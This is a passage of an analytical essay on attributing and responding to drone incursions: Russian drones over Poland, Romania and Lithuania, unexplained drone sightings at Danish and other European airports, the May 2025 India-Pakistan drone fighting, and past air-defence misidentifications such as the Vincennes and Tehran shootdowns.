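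Lithuania followed this logic in September. Italian jets shot down a drone near the village of Pratkūnai after it flew along the edge of populated areas for about 30 minutes, according to ABC News' *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026). It was the first drone shot down over the country. It probably came from Belarus and was probably carrying explosives, but officials declined to say whose it was. The defence minister asked people to wait for the investigation instead of speculating, according to Lrytas' *Kaunas is the ongoing investigation into the downed drone* (2026).

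Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) describes two failed attempts on 11 November to destroy a drone that had crossed from Belarus at night, strayed briefly into Poland and turned back north. Before those attempts, jets found it near Kaunas, Lithuania's second-largest city, but held fire because there were homes below. The drone later flew on into Latvia. One missile missed and landed near the village of Eiminiškės, where police sent an anti-terrorist unit and forensic experts, according to Daily Baltic's *Missile fired at drone falls in Biržai district* (2026). A military official thought the drone might have gone astray during a large Ukrainian attack on Russia that night.

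No one was reported hurt. After what had happened to the house in Wyryki, holding fire over Kaunas was sensible, but it also meant that NATO was least likely to shoot the drone down when it was above the people the mission is supposed to protect.

### Would a harder response deter Russia?

Those who want a harder response believe that Russia is testing the alliance. In June 2025 Bruno Kahl, then head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said that some people in Moscow doubted that Article 5 would work and wanted to find out. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary-general, said on the eve of the Lithuanian shootdown that Russia was "increasingly reckless". On 20 November 2026 two Russian missiles and a suspected Russian drone fell in Poland, near where European forces were holding exercises. Mediafax's *Alertă în Polonia* (2026) reports that Tusk thought the incident looked like a deliberate provocation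 and that Rutte called it a serious violation of Polish airspace.

Schelling's point about conspicuous limits supports this side. "No drones" is such a limit, and an alliance that tolerates 19 drones may have trouble explaining why it objects to 40. Russia also learns from every crossing, even an accidental one, how soon radar detects a drone, where pilots refuse to fire and how long governments take to agree.

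The argument for caution rests on the same uncertainty about intent. Suppose retaliating against Russia for an accident would be 20 times as harmful as ignoring a deliberate test. Retaliation then makes sense only if the government is more than 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 per cent, sure that the incursion was deliberate. If repeated tests made each ignored one more harmful, so that the ratio fell to 4, the government would still need to be more than 80 per cent sure. The numbers are invented, but they show why both sides of the debate can reason well and still disagree. One side worries mainly about the growing harm from doing nothing, and the other about war over a faulty receiver. No public evidence on Poland or Galați supports anything close to 95 per cent certainty that the incursion was deliberate.

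Shooting down the drone itself needs far less certainty, because it does little harm if the drone had only strayed off course. NATO has largely dropped its restraint towards uncrewed aircraft, but it has so far remained restrained towards Russia, using sanctions and measures involving consulates and ambassadors instead of strikes. Russia has not visibly retaliated for any of the shootdowns, which is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's work on drone losses.

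The shootdowns have not stopped the incursions. Drones returned to Romania in August and October after three losses in July. Supporters of a harder line can argue that losing a cheap drone is no punishment, while opponents can argue that shootdowns cannot deter accidental crossings. If Russia planned the crossings, they should become rarer or move elsewhere when the allies respond more firmly. If they were accidental, their number should rise and fall with the number of drones that Russia launches near the border. Nobody has published figures detailed enough to tell these patterns apart.

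The risk would be greater if pilots applied the new rules to aircraft with crews. After the Estonian complaint in September 2025, Trump said that NATO countries should shoot down Russian planes that enter their airspace, and Russia's ambassador in Paris replied that this would mean war. When Turkey shot down a Russian plane in 2015, Russia retaliated but did not go to war.

The crash of 20 November suggests that missiles pose a different difficulty. A cruise missile flies at about 800 kilometres an hour, more than four times as fast as a Geran-2, and usually carries a much larger warhead. It would take less than a minute to cover the 12 kilometres that the Galați drone flew over Romania.

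## Unidentified drones over European airports, 2025

The wreckage of Russian drones in Poland and Romania left little doubt about who had launched them. When Copenhagen Airport closed on 22 September 2025 because of reported drones, nobody found any wreckage. After a nine-month investigation, the Danish police could not say whether there had been any drones or, if there had, whose they were.

At about 7.30 that evening an air traffic controller reported two or three drones over the airport. The airport closed for about four hours, disrupting 190 flights, according to *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* by Edwards, O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026). Oslo's airport closed the same night. Over the next four days people reported drones at four smaller Danish airports and near several military bases. The timing added to the alarm, because Polish and Dutch jets had shot down Russian drones less than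 two weeks earlier and EU leaders were about to meet in Copenhagen.

Danish officials were confident that there had been drones but cautious about blaming Russia. By the next day the police had concluded that the pilot was "a capable operator" who wanted to show off, but a deputy inspector, asked about Russia, replied, "We don't know at this point" (Dawn's *Copenhagen, Oslo airports reopen after drone sightings*). DW reported that Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident the most serious attack yet on Denmark's critical infrastructure and did not rule out any culprit. Russia denied any involvement. According to a minister's speaking notes for a parliamentary hearing on 8 October, there was "no doubt" about drone activity over Denmark (Folketinget's *Talepapir*, 2025).

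The Danish government considered asking for NATO consultations under Article 4 but decided against it (OSW, 2025). Allies sent several hundred troops and advisers with anti-drone equipment. Denmark banned civilian drones during the week of the summit so that nobody would mistake a legal drone for an enemy one (Euronews, 2025). Police told local mayors in a confidential briefing that nothing suggested an intention to harm people or property (Københavns Politi, 2025).

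Munich's airport halted flights in early October. According to DroneXL (2025), a classified German report identified the drones there as military reconnaissance aircraft. In early November Brussels Airport closed, and for three nights in a row people reported drones around Kleine-Brogel, a Belgian air base that stores American nuclear bombs. Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, said it looked like a spy operation. The base's jammers had failed, and he thought the operators had adapted to their frequencies, which an amateur would not know how to do. Later that month up to ten drones were reported at Volkel, a Dutch base with a similar nuclear role. Guards fired at some of them but recovered nothing.

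### What the Danish investigations found

On 25 June 2026 the Copenhagen police closed their case without a suspect. They could neither confirm nor rule out drones at the airport (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, 2026). They had interviewed witnesses, watched video and checked air and ship traffic data (B.T., *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning*, 2026). Eight of Denmark's 12 police districts had finished their inquiries by then, and none could establish that illegal drones had flown (B.T., *Medie*, 2026). The justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, responded that adversaries in hybrid warfare, meaning covert attacks short of open war, do not reveal themselves. He may be right, but the police would also have found no suspect if there had been no adversary.

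The armed forces reached a different conclusion. Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), the Danish Defence Command's summary of its evaluation, covers nearly 200 reports from military units between 22 September and 6 October 2025. Some of the objects may have been gliders, but the Defence Command believes several were drones. At one air station, observers used thermal imaging to confirm drones and tried to jam them, without visible effect. The two conclusions are compatible because the police were looking for someone to charge, while the armed forces accepted soldiers' reports and technical information that might not convince a court.

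The same evaluation gives reasons to distrust the totals. The armed forces had no record of how many drones normally flew over their bases, so they could not tell how unusual that fortnight was. Reports rose in the same period that the armed forces posted extra soldiers to watch the sky. Until 29 September, they filed every report as a "drone incident", whether or not anyone had confirmed that a drone was there.

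On 28 September soldiers at the Borris training area fired 43 rifle shots at an object that witnesses placed 150 to 200 metres up. About 15 minutes earlier they had checked another object on a flight-tracking service and found it was an airliner at 2,800 metres. The Defence Command says there was no relevant air traffic when the soldiers fired, at about 20:20, and considers it unlikely that they shot at a crewed aircraft. Danish broadcaster TV 2 later found messages local residents had sent at 20:09 about shots at a passing plane, according to *Copenhagen airport closure due to reported drone activity*, a discussion on the sceptics' forum Metabunk. The residents said they heard no gunfire after that. If they are right, the soldiers may have fired at the airliner.

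Contributors to the same discussion report that the Technical University of Denmark spent eight months analysing radar data from Copenhagen Airport and found two unexplained tracks. One came from a radar built to detect birds. The other, on the main radar, moved over the sea at about 100 kilometres an hour. That speed would suit a drone, but a single track could also be an error caused by the weather.

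The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the specialist website Dronewatch reviewed about 60 sightings in 11 countries from August to November 2025. They could confirm only four as Russian drones, all in Poland, Romania or Moldova, and at least 14 others had ordinary explanations, including planes, helicopters, ships, stars and three hobby or tourist drones (The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025)). More than 40 sightings were neither confirmed nor explained. The review undermines any claim that investigators had traced the airport closures to Russia, but it does not show that all the witnesses were mistaken.

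### Did Russia launch drones from ships?

In July 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, published the most detailed case against Russia. Edwards, O'Loughlin and Bearn of the IISS argue that Russia launched drones from ships, including those of its shadow fleet, the ageing tankers that carry Russian oil under obscure ownership to evade sanctions. The IISS worked with Germany's Hanns Seidel Foundation, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Shadow Fleet’s Sky War* (2026), and Burrows (2026) reported the main finding for the Associated Press in *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe*.

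They compiled 144 sightings in 13 countries between August 2024 and February 2026, after removing those they judged to be hobby flights or spillover from the war in Ukraine. About 48 per cent were over military sites and 18 per cent over civilian airports. They then compared the sightings with ship-tracking data, ACLED's records of sabotage and airspace incursions, media reports, and interviews with European officials. Their confidence varies from claim to claim:

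| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Russia conducted a drone campaign over Europe | Highly likely |
| Russian-linked ships launched or recovered some of the drones | Likely |
| The Kremlin directed the campaign centrally | Medium confidence |

The last claim is weaker because Russia's intelligence agencies may have been competing with one another, or hiring petty criminals online, without any common plan. Edwards and colleagues also accept that many sightings may have been false and that no government has publicly tied a particular shadow-fleet ship to a particular incident.

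The best example of a suspected drone launch from a ship comes from 26 February 2026, when Swedish forces jammed a drone near the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle, then visiting Malmö. By the next day Sweden had said that the drone was probably Russian, and the Swedish military assessed that it had come from the Russian ship Zhigulevsk. The case shows that Russia can launch drones from ships and is willing to do so near a NATO warship. But it is little evidence about whether oil tankers launch drones, because the Zhigulevsk is a naval intelligence vessel. On 3 January 2025 police officers saw up to 20 large drones over the Danish port of Køge before the drones disappeared out to sea. Several shadow-fleet tankers were around Denmark that night, but nobody has shown that any of them launched the drones.

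Most of the other evidence is that a suspicious ship was near a sighting. Russia exports much of its oil through the Baltic, so shadow-fleet tankers pass Denmark constantly. If at least one were within drone range of Copenhagen on nine nights out of ten, finding one nearby would multiply the odds of a ship launch by at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. An investigator who had thought a ship launch 50 per cent likely should then think it about 53 per cent likely. Edwards and colleagues map the ships on nights with sightings but not on ordinary nights, so readers cannot tell the real figure. Separately, German journalism students matched the odd movements of three ships to 19 overflights, in a year when Germany's federal police counted 1,072 incidents.

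The increase in sightings, from an average of four a month to 22.5 a month between September and December 2025, is also ambiguous. Russia may have expanded its campaign, or the Polish and Danish incidents may have made people watch the sky more closely.

Edwards and colleagues reply to sceptics that European sensors are too poor to confirm many drones, so most sightings would go unconfirmed whether or not they were genuine. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of confirmation as proof of Russia's innocence. But they also suggest that many false reports are consistent with a Russian plan to create confusion. If both confirmed and false sightings count as evidence of a campaign, hardly any result could count against it.

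The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia’s “shadow fleet” to drones in Europe* summarises a rebuttal by Dronewatch, which points out that nobody has produced wreckage, video or intercepted control signals linking a specific drone to a specific ship, and that some of the suspected ships were more than 100 kilometres away. Investigators traced one sighting at Lakenheath, a British base used by the US Air Force, to an American F-15 fighter, and one in Belgium to a police helicopter. Danish police found no link between the ships they inspected and the sightings. These findings weaken the case but don't refute it, since the F-15 explains only one of the nights at Lakenheath. Dronewatch also objects to describing the ship launches as "highly likely", although the IISS calls them only "likely".

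### How investigators identify an operator

Investigators have to establish what a drone was, where it took off and who gave the order, and no single kind of evidence establishes all three.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | The model, and sometimes the stored route | Within hours in Poland; never at Copenhagen |
| Radar track | Speed, height and direction | After eight months of analysis at Copenhagen |
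| Radio signals | The pilot's position, if someone is steering | At once, if a receiver is in range |
| Launch site | The crew and their equipment | About a day at Malmö; six days for the tanker Boracay |
| Intelligence and testimony | Orders and motives | 13 months for the drones over Pyongyang |

A drone on a programmed route may send no signals. Drones that fell in Poland reportedly carried Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards, so their signals could have travelled over ordinary mobile networks among millions of phone calls. A ship used as a launch site can move, and its crew can throw drones overboard before anyone arrives. Intelligence may be the only evidence that someone ordered a flight, but agencies often cannot publish it without exposing their sources.

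The political demand for an answer comes much faster than the evidence. Danish police publicly described the operator's abilities within a day, but the radar analysis that might have supported their description took eight months. The Defence Command also needed to know who owned a drone before deciding what kind of offence it was, because under international law only a state can violate another state's sovereignty. An illegal flight by anyone else is a matter for the police. A similar delay between accusation and evidence is common after cyberattacks and could follow harm done by AI agents.

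How quickly a drone can be identified depends largely on preparation. Sweden could identify one quickly at Malmö because its forces were already guarding an aircraft carrier and a known Russian spy ship was close by. Copenhagen had neither advantage. The Defence Command now plans to add acoustic, radio and camera sensors and combine their data. This would help with the next sighting, but it cannot show who ordered the flight.

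### Blaming the innocent and missing the guilty

Several ships came under suspicion because of their locations. The Oslo Carrier 3, a Norwegian-owned cargo ship, was sailing past Copenhagen Airport when the airport closed, and its managers recruit Russian crew through an office in Kaliningrad (newsinenglish.no's *Norwegian-owned ship sailed into drone drama*). Another cargo ship, the Hav Dolphin, had been anchored off the German port of Kiel. Searchers found nothing suspicious on board, but according to The Insider, investigators still thought its slow approach might indicate spying. Its owner denied that police had inspected it and said it had been waiting for orders. French commandos boarded the tanker Boracay on 28 September 2025 and found two employees of a Russian security company. President Emmanuel Macron said he would "remain very careful" about any link to the Danish drones (Dawn's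 *French navy boards Russia 'shadow fleet' ship*). His caution was sensible, because the contractors' presence was a good reason to watch the tanker but did not show that it had launched anything.

Waiting for proof has risks too. If Russia did fly drones over Kleine-Brogel, it learned how the Belgians jam them and faced no consequences. A government that treats every unproven case as a false alarm will miss real incursions, especially while its sensors are poor.

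The United States made both kinds of error in February 2023. A Chinese balloon had entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January and drifted over Montana, where the United States keeps some of its nuclear missiles. The Pentagon disclosed the balloon on 2 February, and the next day the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a visit to Beijing. A fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February. China admitted that the balloon was its own but said it was a civilian weather research craft that had blown off course, so the two governments argued about intent rather than attribution.

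General Glen VanHerck, who commanded North American air defence, then acknowledged that his forces had missed earlier Chinese balloons, partly because their radars filtered out small, slow objects. After the military relaxed the filters, it began to notice many more objects, as people in Denmark did when they looked harder. Between 10 and 12 February American fighters shot down three unidentified objects, over Alaska, the Canadian territory of Yukon and Lake Huron. On 16 February President Joe Biden said that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers, and that nothing connected them to China.

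The three mistaken shootdowns did little diplomatic harm, since Washington had not accused anyone of sending the objects. The crisis came from the balloon, which Washington had identified correctly, and Blinken did not reach Beijing until June. The Pentagon said that month that the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States. Better attribution does not always calm a dispute, because a government that knows who sent an object also comes under pressure to respond.

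European airports still close because of drones that nobody can explain. Luxembourg's airport halted flights for several hours on 18 September 2026 (Meduza, *Luxembourg's only airport halted flights for hours after 'unauthorized drones' were detected* (2026)). Cologne/Bonn closed for about two and a half hours on 27 November, and neither the airport nor air traffic control gave a cause (*Drohne unterbricht Flugbetrieb in Köln/Bonn* (2026)). They needed only to suspect that something was in the air to close a runway, and did not have to accuse anyone. Accusations are harder to sustain. After drones fell near Leipzig in August 2026, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Germany had offered no proof that they were Russian (Мамаев (2026), *Аэропорт Кельна закрывали на 2,5 часа из-за неизвестного беспилотника*).

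## Drones between India and Pakistan, May 2025

Drones crossed between India and Pakistan in May 2025, although Pakistan at first denied that any of them were its own. According to the BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict*, no two nuclear-armed neighbours had fought with drones before. The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen attacked tourists near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and killed 26 people. The first drones flew 15 days later, as part of India's response.

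### Four days of fighting

The Resistance Front, a militant group, claimed the Pahalgam massacre and then withdrew the claim. India considers the group an offshoot of Lashkar-e-Taiba, which is based in Pakistan, and accused the Pakistani state of sponsoring the attack. Pakistan denied this, called the massacre a false-flag operation and offered to take part in a neutral investigation, which India refused. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries. Some of the Indians said India refused because, in their view, Pakistan had done little with the evidence India gave it after the 2008 Mumbai attack. India published little evidence about Pahalgam. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), most foreign governments still accepted its conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting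 militants.

India had used force after attacks on its troops in 2016 and 2019, so few observers doubted that it would do so again. Shortly after midnight on 7 May it struck nine sites that it called terrorist camps. The army hit seven of them, close to Indian-administered Kashmir, with guided artillery and drones. The air force fired missiles and glide bombs at the other two, which were deeper inside Pakistan, in Muridke and Bahawalpur. Pakistan said 40 civilians died, while India said it had killed over 100 terrorists. Pakistan then shot down several Indian jets over Indian territory. Ganguly and Warren (2025) note in *Escalation Risks Rising* that neither air force flew a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace during the conflict.

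That night Pakistan sent drones towards military sites in northern and western India (15 sites, by India's count). The next morning India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, which can home in on radar signals and explode on impact. India described its response as "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Both sides attacked again on the night of 8 to 9 May.

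Early on 10 May India fired missiles at 11 Pakistani military sites, most of them air bases. Explosions at one base, Nur Khan, woke people in nearby Islamabad. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and large explosive drones at Indian bases. India had apparently intercepted a Pakistani missile shortly after midnight, before its own strikes began. But Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the attack on Nur Khan had left "no option but to retaliate", BusinessWorld reported. The Stimson Center thinks that by then neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to retaliate.

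Later that morning the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, apparently persuaded Pakistan's army chief to seek a ceasefire. The two countries' directors of military operations spoke by hotline that afternoon and agreed to stop fighting at 17:00, Indian time. President Trump credited American mediation, but India said the two sides had negotiated the ceasefire directly. The fighting killed fewer than 200 people, many of them along the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, where the armies exchanged artillery, mortar and small-arms fire throughout.

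### Claims and evidence

Outsiders can confirm that both sides launched drones, but not how many. Layton (2025), in an account for the Australian air force's research centre, reports Indian figures that Pakistan launched 300 to 400 drones in one night and that Indian defences engaged about 600 over the whole conflict. Ladwig (2026) cites Adrien Fontanellaz's estimate that Pakistan launched over 300 on the first night and about 600 on the second. If that estimate and the Indian total of 600 are both right, Indian defences left at least a third of the drones unengaged. Layton also states as fact that India lost 48 drones in one round of attacks, but that number comes from Pakistan's military.

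| Claim | Made by | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 Pakistani drones engaged | India | Heavy anti-aircraft fire, and wreckage of large drones on 10 May, but no total |
| 77 Indian drones shot down by 9 May | Pakistan | Wreckage in several places on 8 May and less evidence from the next night, but no total |
| Air-defence radar at Lahore disabled | India | Pakistan admitted "partial damage" to equipment in one attack and four wounded soldiers |
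| Six Indian jets shot down on 7 May | Pakistan | Evidence of up to four crashes; India later confirmed at least three losses |
| 11 Pakistani military sites hit on 10 May | India | Satellite images of damage at most of the air bases |
| Major damage at 15 Indian air bases | Pakistan | No clear images; India admitted limited damage at four sites |

The lack of visible damage in India is weaker evidence that Pakistan's drones failed than that its missiles did. The largest Pakistani drone identified in India probably carries a warhead no more than a tenth the size of those on India's cruise missiles, so satellite images might not show what it hit. Pakistan's ballistic missiles carry much larger warheads, so the Stimson Center thinks the lack of visible damage means that most or all of them missed or were intercepted.

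### False reports

Some Indian television channels reported that Islamabad had fallen. McClafferty describes fabricated recordings in which Indian officials apologised to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders conceded defeat. At about 01:45 on 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman claimed that India had fired six missiles that landed in India, five of them on Amritsar, a city sacred to Sikhs. No evidence supports this claim. The Stimson Center suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs of the coming Indian strikes.

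According to another rumour, India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha air base, and caused a radiation leak. The Indian Air Force denied it, and one video shared as proof dated from 2015. But Ladwig reports that satellite images later confirmed strikes on the entrances to an underground complex near Sargodha that reputedly holds some of Pakistan's warheads. He found no evidence that India had targeted the warheads themselves. If he is right, people were wrong to dismiss the whole story because the leak was false.

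McClafferty warns that false reports could have led to inadvertent escalation, though nobody has shown that a leader acted on a forged recording. Pakistan's official denials probably did more harm. Its spokesmen denied until the last night that Pakistan had launched drone raids, so the Pakistani public saw India's attack on the radars as fresh aggression instead of a reply. Some members of the Pakistani elite privately complained that their government should have hit back the night before, which it apparently had. Governments usually deny attacks to avoid retaliation, but these denials added to the pressure on Pakistan's leaders to attack again.

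India's silence about its losses may have helped limit the conflict. During the fighting it neither confirmed nor denied that it had lost jets, and it did not immediately retaliate for them. Ladwig takes this as a sign that its leaders cared more about limiting the conflict than about repairing their reputation. Keeping quiet also spared them an argument at home about avenging the losses.

### Did the drones slow the escalation or drive it?

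After India lost jets on 7 May, both air forces had reason to keep their pilots out of danger. Drones let them keep attacking without sending crews towards enemy missiles, and the drones killed few people. The Wire places the drone raids on the middle rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder. Neither government publicly cited the loss of its drones as a reason for its next attack, which fits Lin-Greenberg's findings. On this reading, the drones let leaders respond to each other's attacks while they looked for a way to end the fighting.

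But diplomats made little use of the extra time. On 8 May the US vice president, J.D. Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". He phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, the next evening, after American officials received intelligence that alarmed them.

Ladwig considers drones a "central escalatory dynamic" in the conflict. Pakistan's raids combined cheap decoys with armed drones. Indian crews might have to switch on their radars to find and shoot at them, which could let Pakistani receivers record where the radars were. An unarmed drone could thus help prepare an attack, and a crew could not easily tell whether an approaching drone was spying, harassing or about to strike. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* likewise concludes that drones complicated how both militaries interpreted the escalation ladder.

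India presented its drone attacks on Pakistani radars as a proportionate reply, but disabling radars also served to make its later missile strikes easier. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* argues that this effect was probably not large, because the drones disabled very few systems for the number launched. The drones may still have helped if Pakistani crews kept their radars off to avoid being hit.

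The drones also brought the fighting to Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities. Pakistan's raids had targeted much smaller places, so even Pakistanis who believed India's account could see its reply as an escalation. In explaining the strikes on the air bases, an Indian air marshal cited "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones. This was an official justification, and India may have had other reasons, but it is evidence against the idea that drone attacks merely release tension.

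Whether drones limited or worsened the escalation depends on what the two governments would have done without them. Pakistan's leaders apparently thought that shooting down Indian jets was not enough, and in 2019 they had answered an Indian air strike with aircraft. So on the night of 7 May, drones probably replaced jets or missiles, which would have been more likely to kill. Over the next two days drones contributed more to the escalation, because Pakistan's drone raids gave India a reason to attack the air bases and India's own drones gave it some of the means. But if Pakistan would otherwise have stopped after shooting down the jets, drones prolonged the conflict from the first night.

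### The stability-instability paradox

According to the stability-instability paradox, nuclear deterrence can make small conflicts more likely even as it makes a large war less likely. If two rivals can each destroy the other even after being attacked, neither has much reason to start a nuclear war. Each may then decide that the other will not risk one over a limited attack, so limited attacks seem safer. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the argument in the 1960s.

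*Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the paradox. In the "red-line" version, the fear of nuclear war limits escalation, and fighting below the nuclear level carries little risk of crossing it. In the "brinkmanship" version, that risk is real and states exploit it, as Schelling described.

McClafferty tests the idea with Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald's 2019 scheme, which sorts nuclear crises by how strongly the rivals are tempted to use nuclear weapons first and how well their leaders can control events.

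| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak temptation to go nuclear first | Stability-instability | Brinkmanship |
| Strong temptation to go nuclear first | Staircase | Firestorm |

McClafferty concludes that May 2025 was a stability-instability crisis and that most of the escalation was deliberate. Much of the evidence supports this. India avoided military targets on the first night and did not mobilise its army for an invasion, and there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. Modi said afterwards that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

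Many Pakistani experts reject this interpretation. Pakistan's nuclear policy is meant to deter conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones by leaving open a nuclear response to either. These experts think India tested that policy and gained little, so deterrence held. The outcome cannot settle the argument, because a ceasefire after four days is consistent with both accounts.

The strike on Nur Khan is harder to reconcile with the red-line version. The base is just over a mile from the headquarters that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not meant to threaten the arsenal, but Pakistan could have taken the strike as a sign that India could destroy its nuclear command. That morning Reuters reported, citing the military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the arsenal. Three hours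 later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. If Pakistani leaders feared for their arsenal, the crisis had begun to resemble brinkmanship. But the strike does not explain why Washington first became alarmed, since Vance had called Modi several hours before it.

Nuclear weapons also explain why the fighting stayed limited better than they explain why it grew. During the Kargil War in 1999, India forbade its air force to cross the Line of Control, partly for fear of escalation. In 2025 it fired missiles deep into Pakistan. Both countries had nuclear weapons in both years, so something else must explain the difference. India had become more confident that it could control a limited conflict, and its long-range missiles and drones let it attack without crossing the border. The paradox partly fits the episode, but another crisis between India and Pakistan is a weak test of it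 because, as Johnson notes, scholars have relied heavily on these two countries to support it.

Both governments claimed victory, which may make each more willing to take risks next time. One of McClafferty's interviewees said that the next confrontation "will not start from zero". Because India lost jets to intact air defences, Ganguly and Warren expect it to begin the next conflict by attacking those defences and other military targets. That would probably kill more Pakistani soldiers and might damage the radars that warn Pakistan of a nuclear attack. In 2025 India's missile attack on the air bases came three days after its first strikes, but in such a war both could happen on the same night.

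## Air defences that mistook what they saw

Like the Indian crews who had to guess the purpose of Pakistan's drones in May 2025, air-defence crews have for decades had to interpret uncertain signals, often within minutes. In each of the five cases below, all at tense times, sensors or people misinterpreted what they detected. In total, 507 people died, all but three of them aboard airliners.

| Case | What the sensors showed | What the crew believed | Time to decide | Deaths |
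|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet early-warning centre, September 1983 | Five American missile launches, none of them real | A false alarm | About five minutes | 0 |
| USS Vincennes, Strait of Hormuz, July 1988 | An aircraft climbing, with a civilian transponder code | An Iranian fighter diving to attack | Under four minutes | 290 |
| Tehran, January 2020 | An aircraft in the wrong part of the sky | A cruise missile | Under a minute | 176 |
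| Tower 22, Jordan, January 2024 | An unidentified object approaching | Birds, or something too far away to matter | Four minutes | 3 |
| Near Grozny, Russia, December 2024 | Not published | Not published | Not published | 38 |

### The machine was wrong: 1983

On 26 September 1983, signals from Soviet early-warning satellites indicated one American missile launch, then four more. Soviet officers had reason to take the warning seriously. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that Soviet commanders took for a spy plane, killing all 269 people aboard, and relations with Washington were the worst in years.

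The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm after about five minutes, although the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. He later said that he had expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles and did not fully trust the new system, but that he had been far from certain. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflected off high clouds, which the satellites' sensors had registered as the flames of rocket engines.

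Soviet forces took no action, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log. Popular accounts that credit him with preventing a nuclear war probably go too far, because he did not control any missiles and his commanders would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm an attack. But if he had passed the warning on as genuine, it would have reached leaders who feared a surprise attack and had only minutes to respond.

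### The crew was wrong: the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. Aegis did not use these facts to label the aircraft an airliner, so the crew had to identify it themselves. They told the captain instead that it was descending and gaining speed, and one sailor reported a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably picked it up from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. These findings support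 a narrower claim than the one in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this.

The inquiry concluded that the equipment had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what their screens showed. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

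The design was also partly at fault. The large displays in the control room did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive altitude readings while the ship was firing on the gunboats. Some later analysts point out that the computers had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American plane that was descending far away. A sailor who looked up the old number would have read out the wrong aircraft's altitude. The ship also sent most of its radio warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

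Iran did not retaliate openly. It accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later, and some historians think its leaders took the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to join the war fully. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

### The procedures were wrong: Tehran and Tower 22

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. It expected a counterattack but left its airspace open. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards crew near Tehran's main airport fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off, killing all 176 people aboard.

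Iran's civil aviation authority traced the error to the crew's failure to realign the system with north after the battery last moved, which made every bearing it displayed wrong by 107 degrees. An aircraft to the south-east, leaving the airport, therefore appeared to be in the south-west. The operator reported a target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the required approval, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. A Guards commander said the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

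The display was wrong only because someone had failed to set it up. The battery had also lost contact with its commanders, and the government had let airliners fly past crews it had told to expect an attack. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated but held Iran's senior officials responsible for the conditions that made it possible. Iran denied the shootdown for three days before admitting it, and protests broke out in several cities. The victims' governments took Iran to court and did not use force.

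Mistaken identity can also keep a crew from firing at a real threat, as probably happened at Tower 22. This small American base in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq, housed about 350 soldiers. On 28 January 2024 a militia's drone hit their sleeping quarters, killing three and wounding more than 70. Two US officials said the next day that the crew had probably mistaken the drone for an American one returning from a surveillance flight (Martinez, Flaherty and Kingston, 2024, *Enemy drone that hit US base in Jordan possibly confused*).

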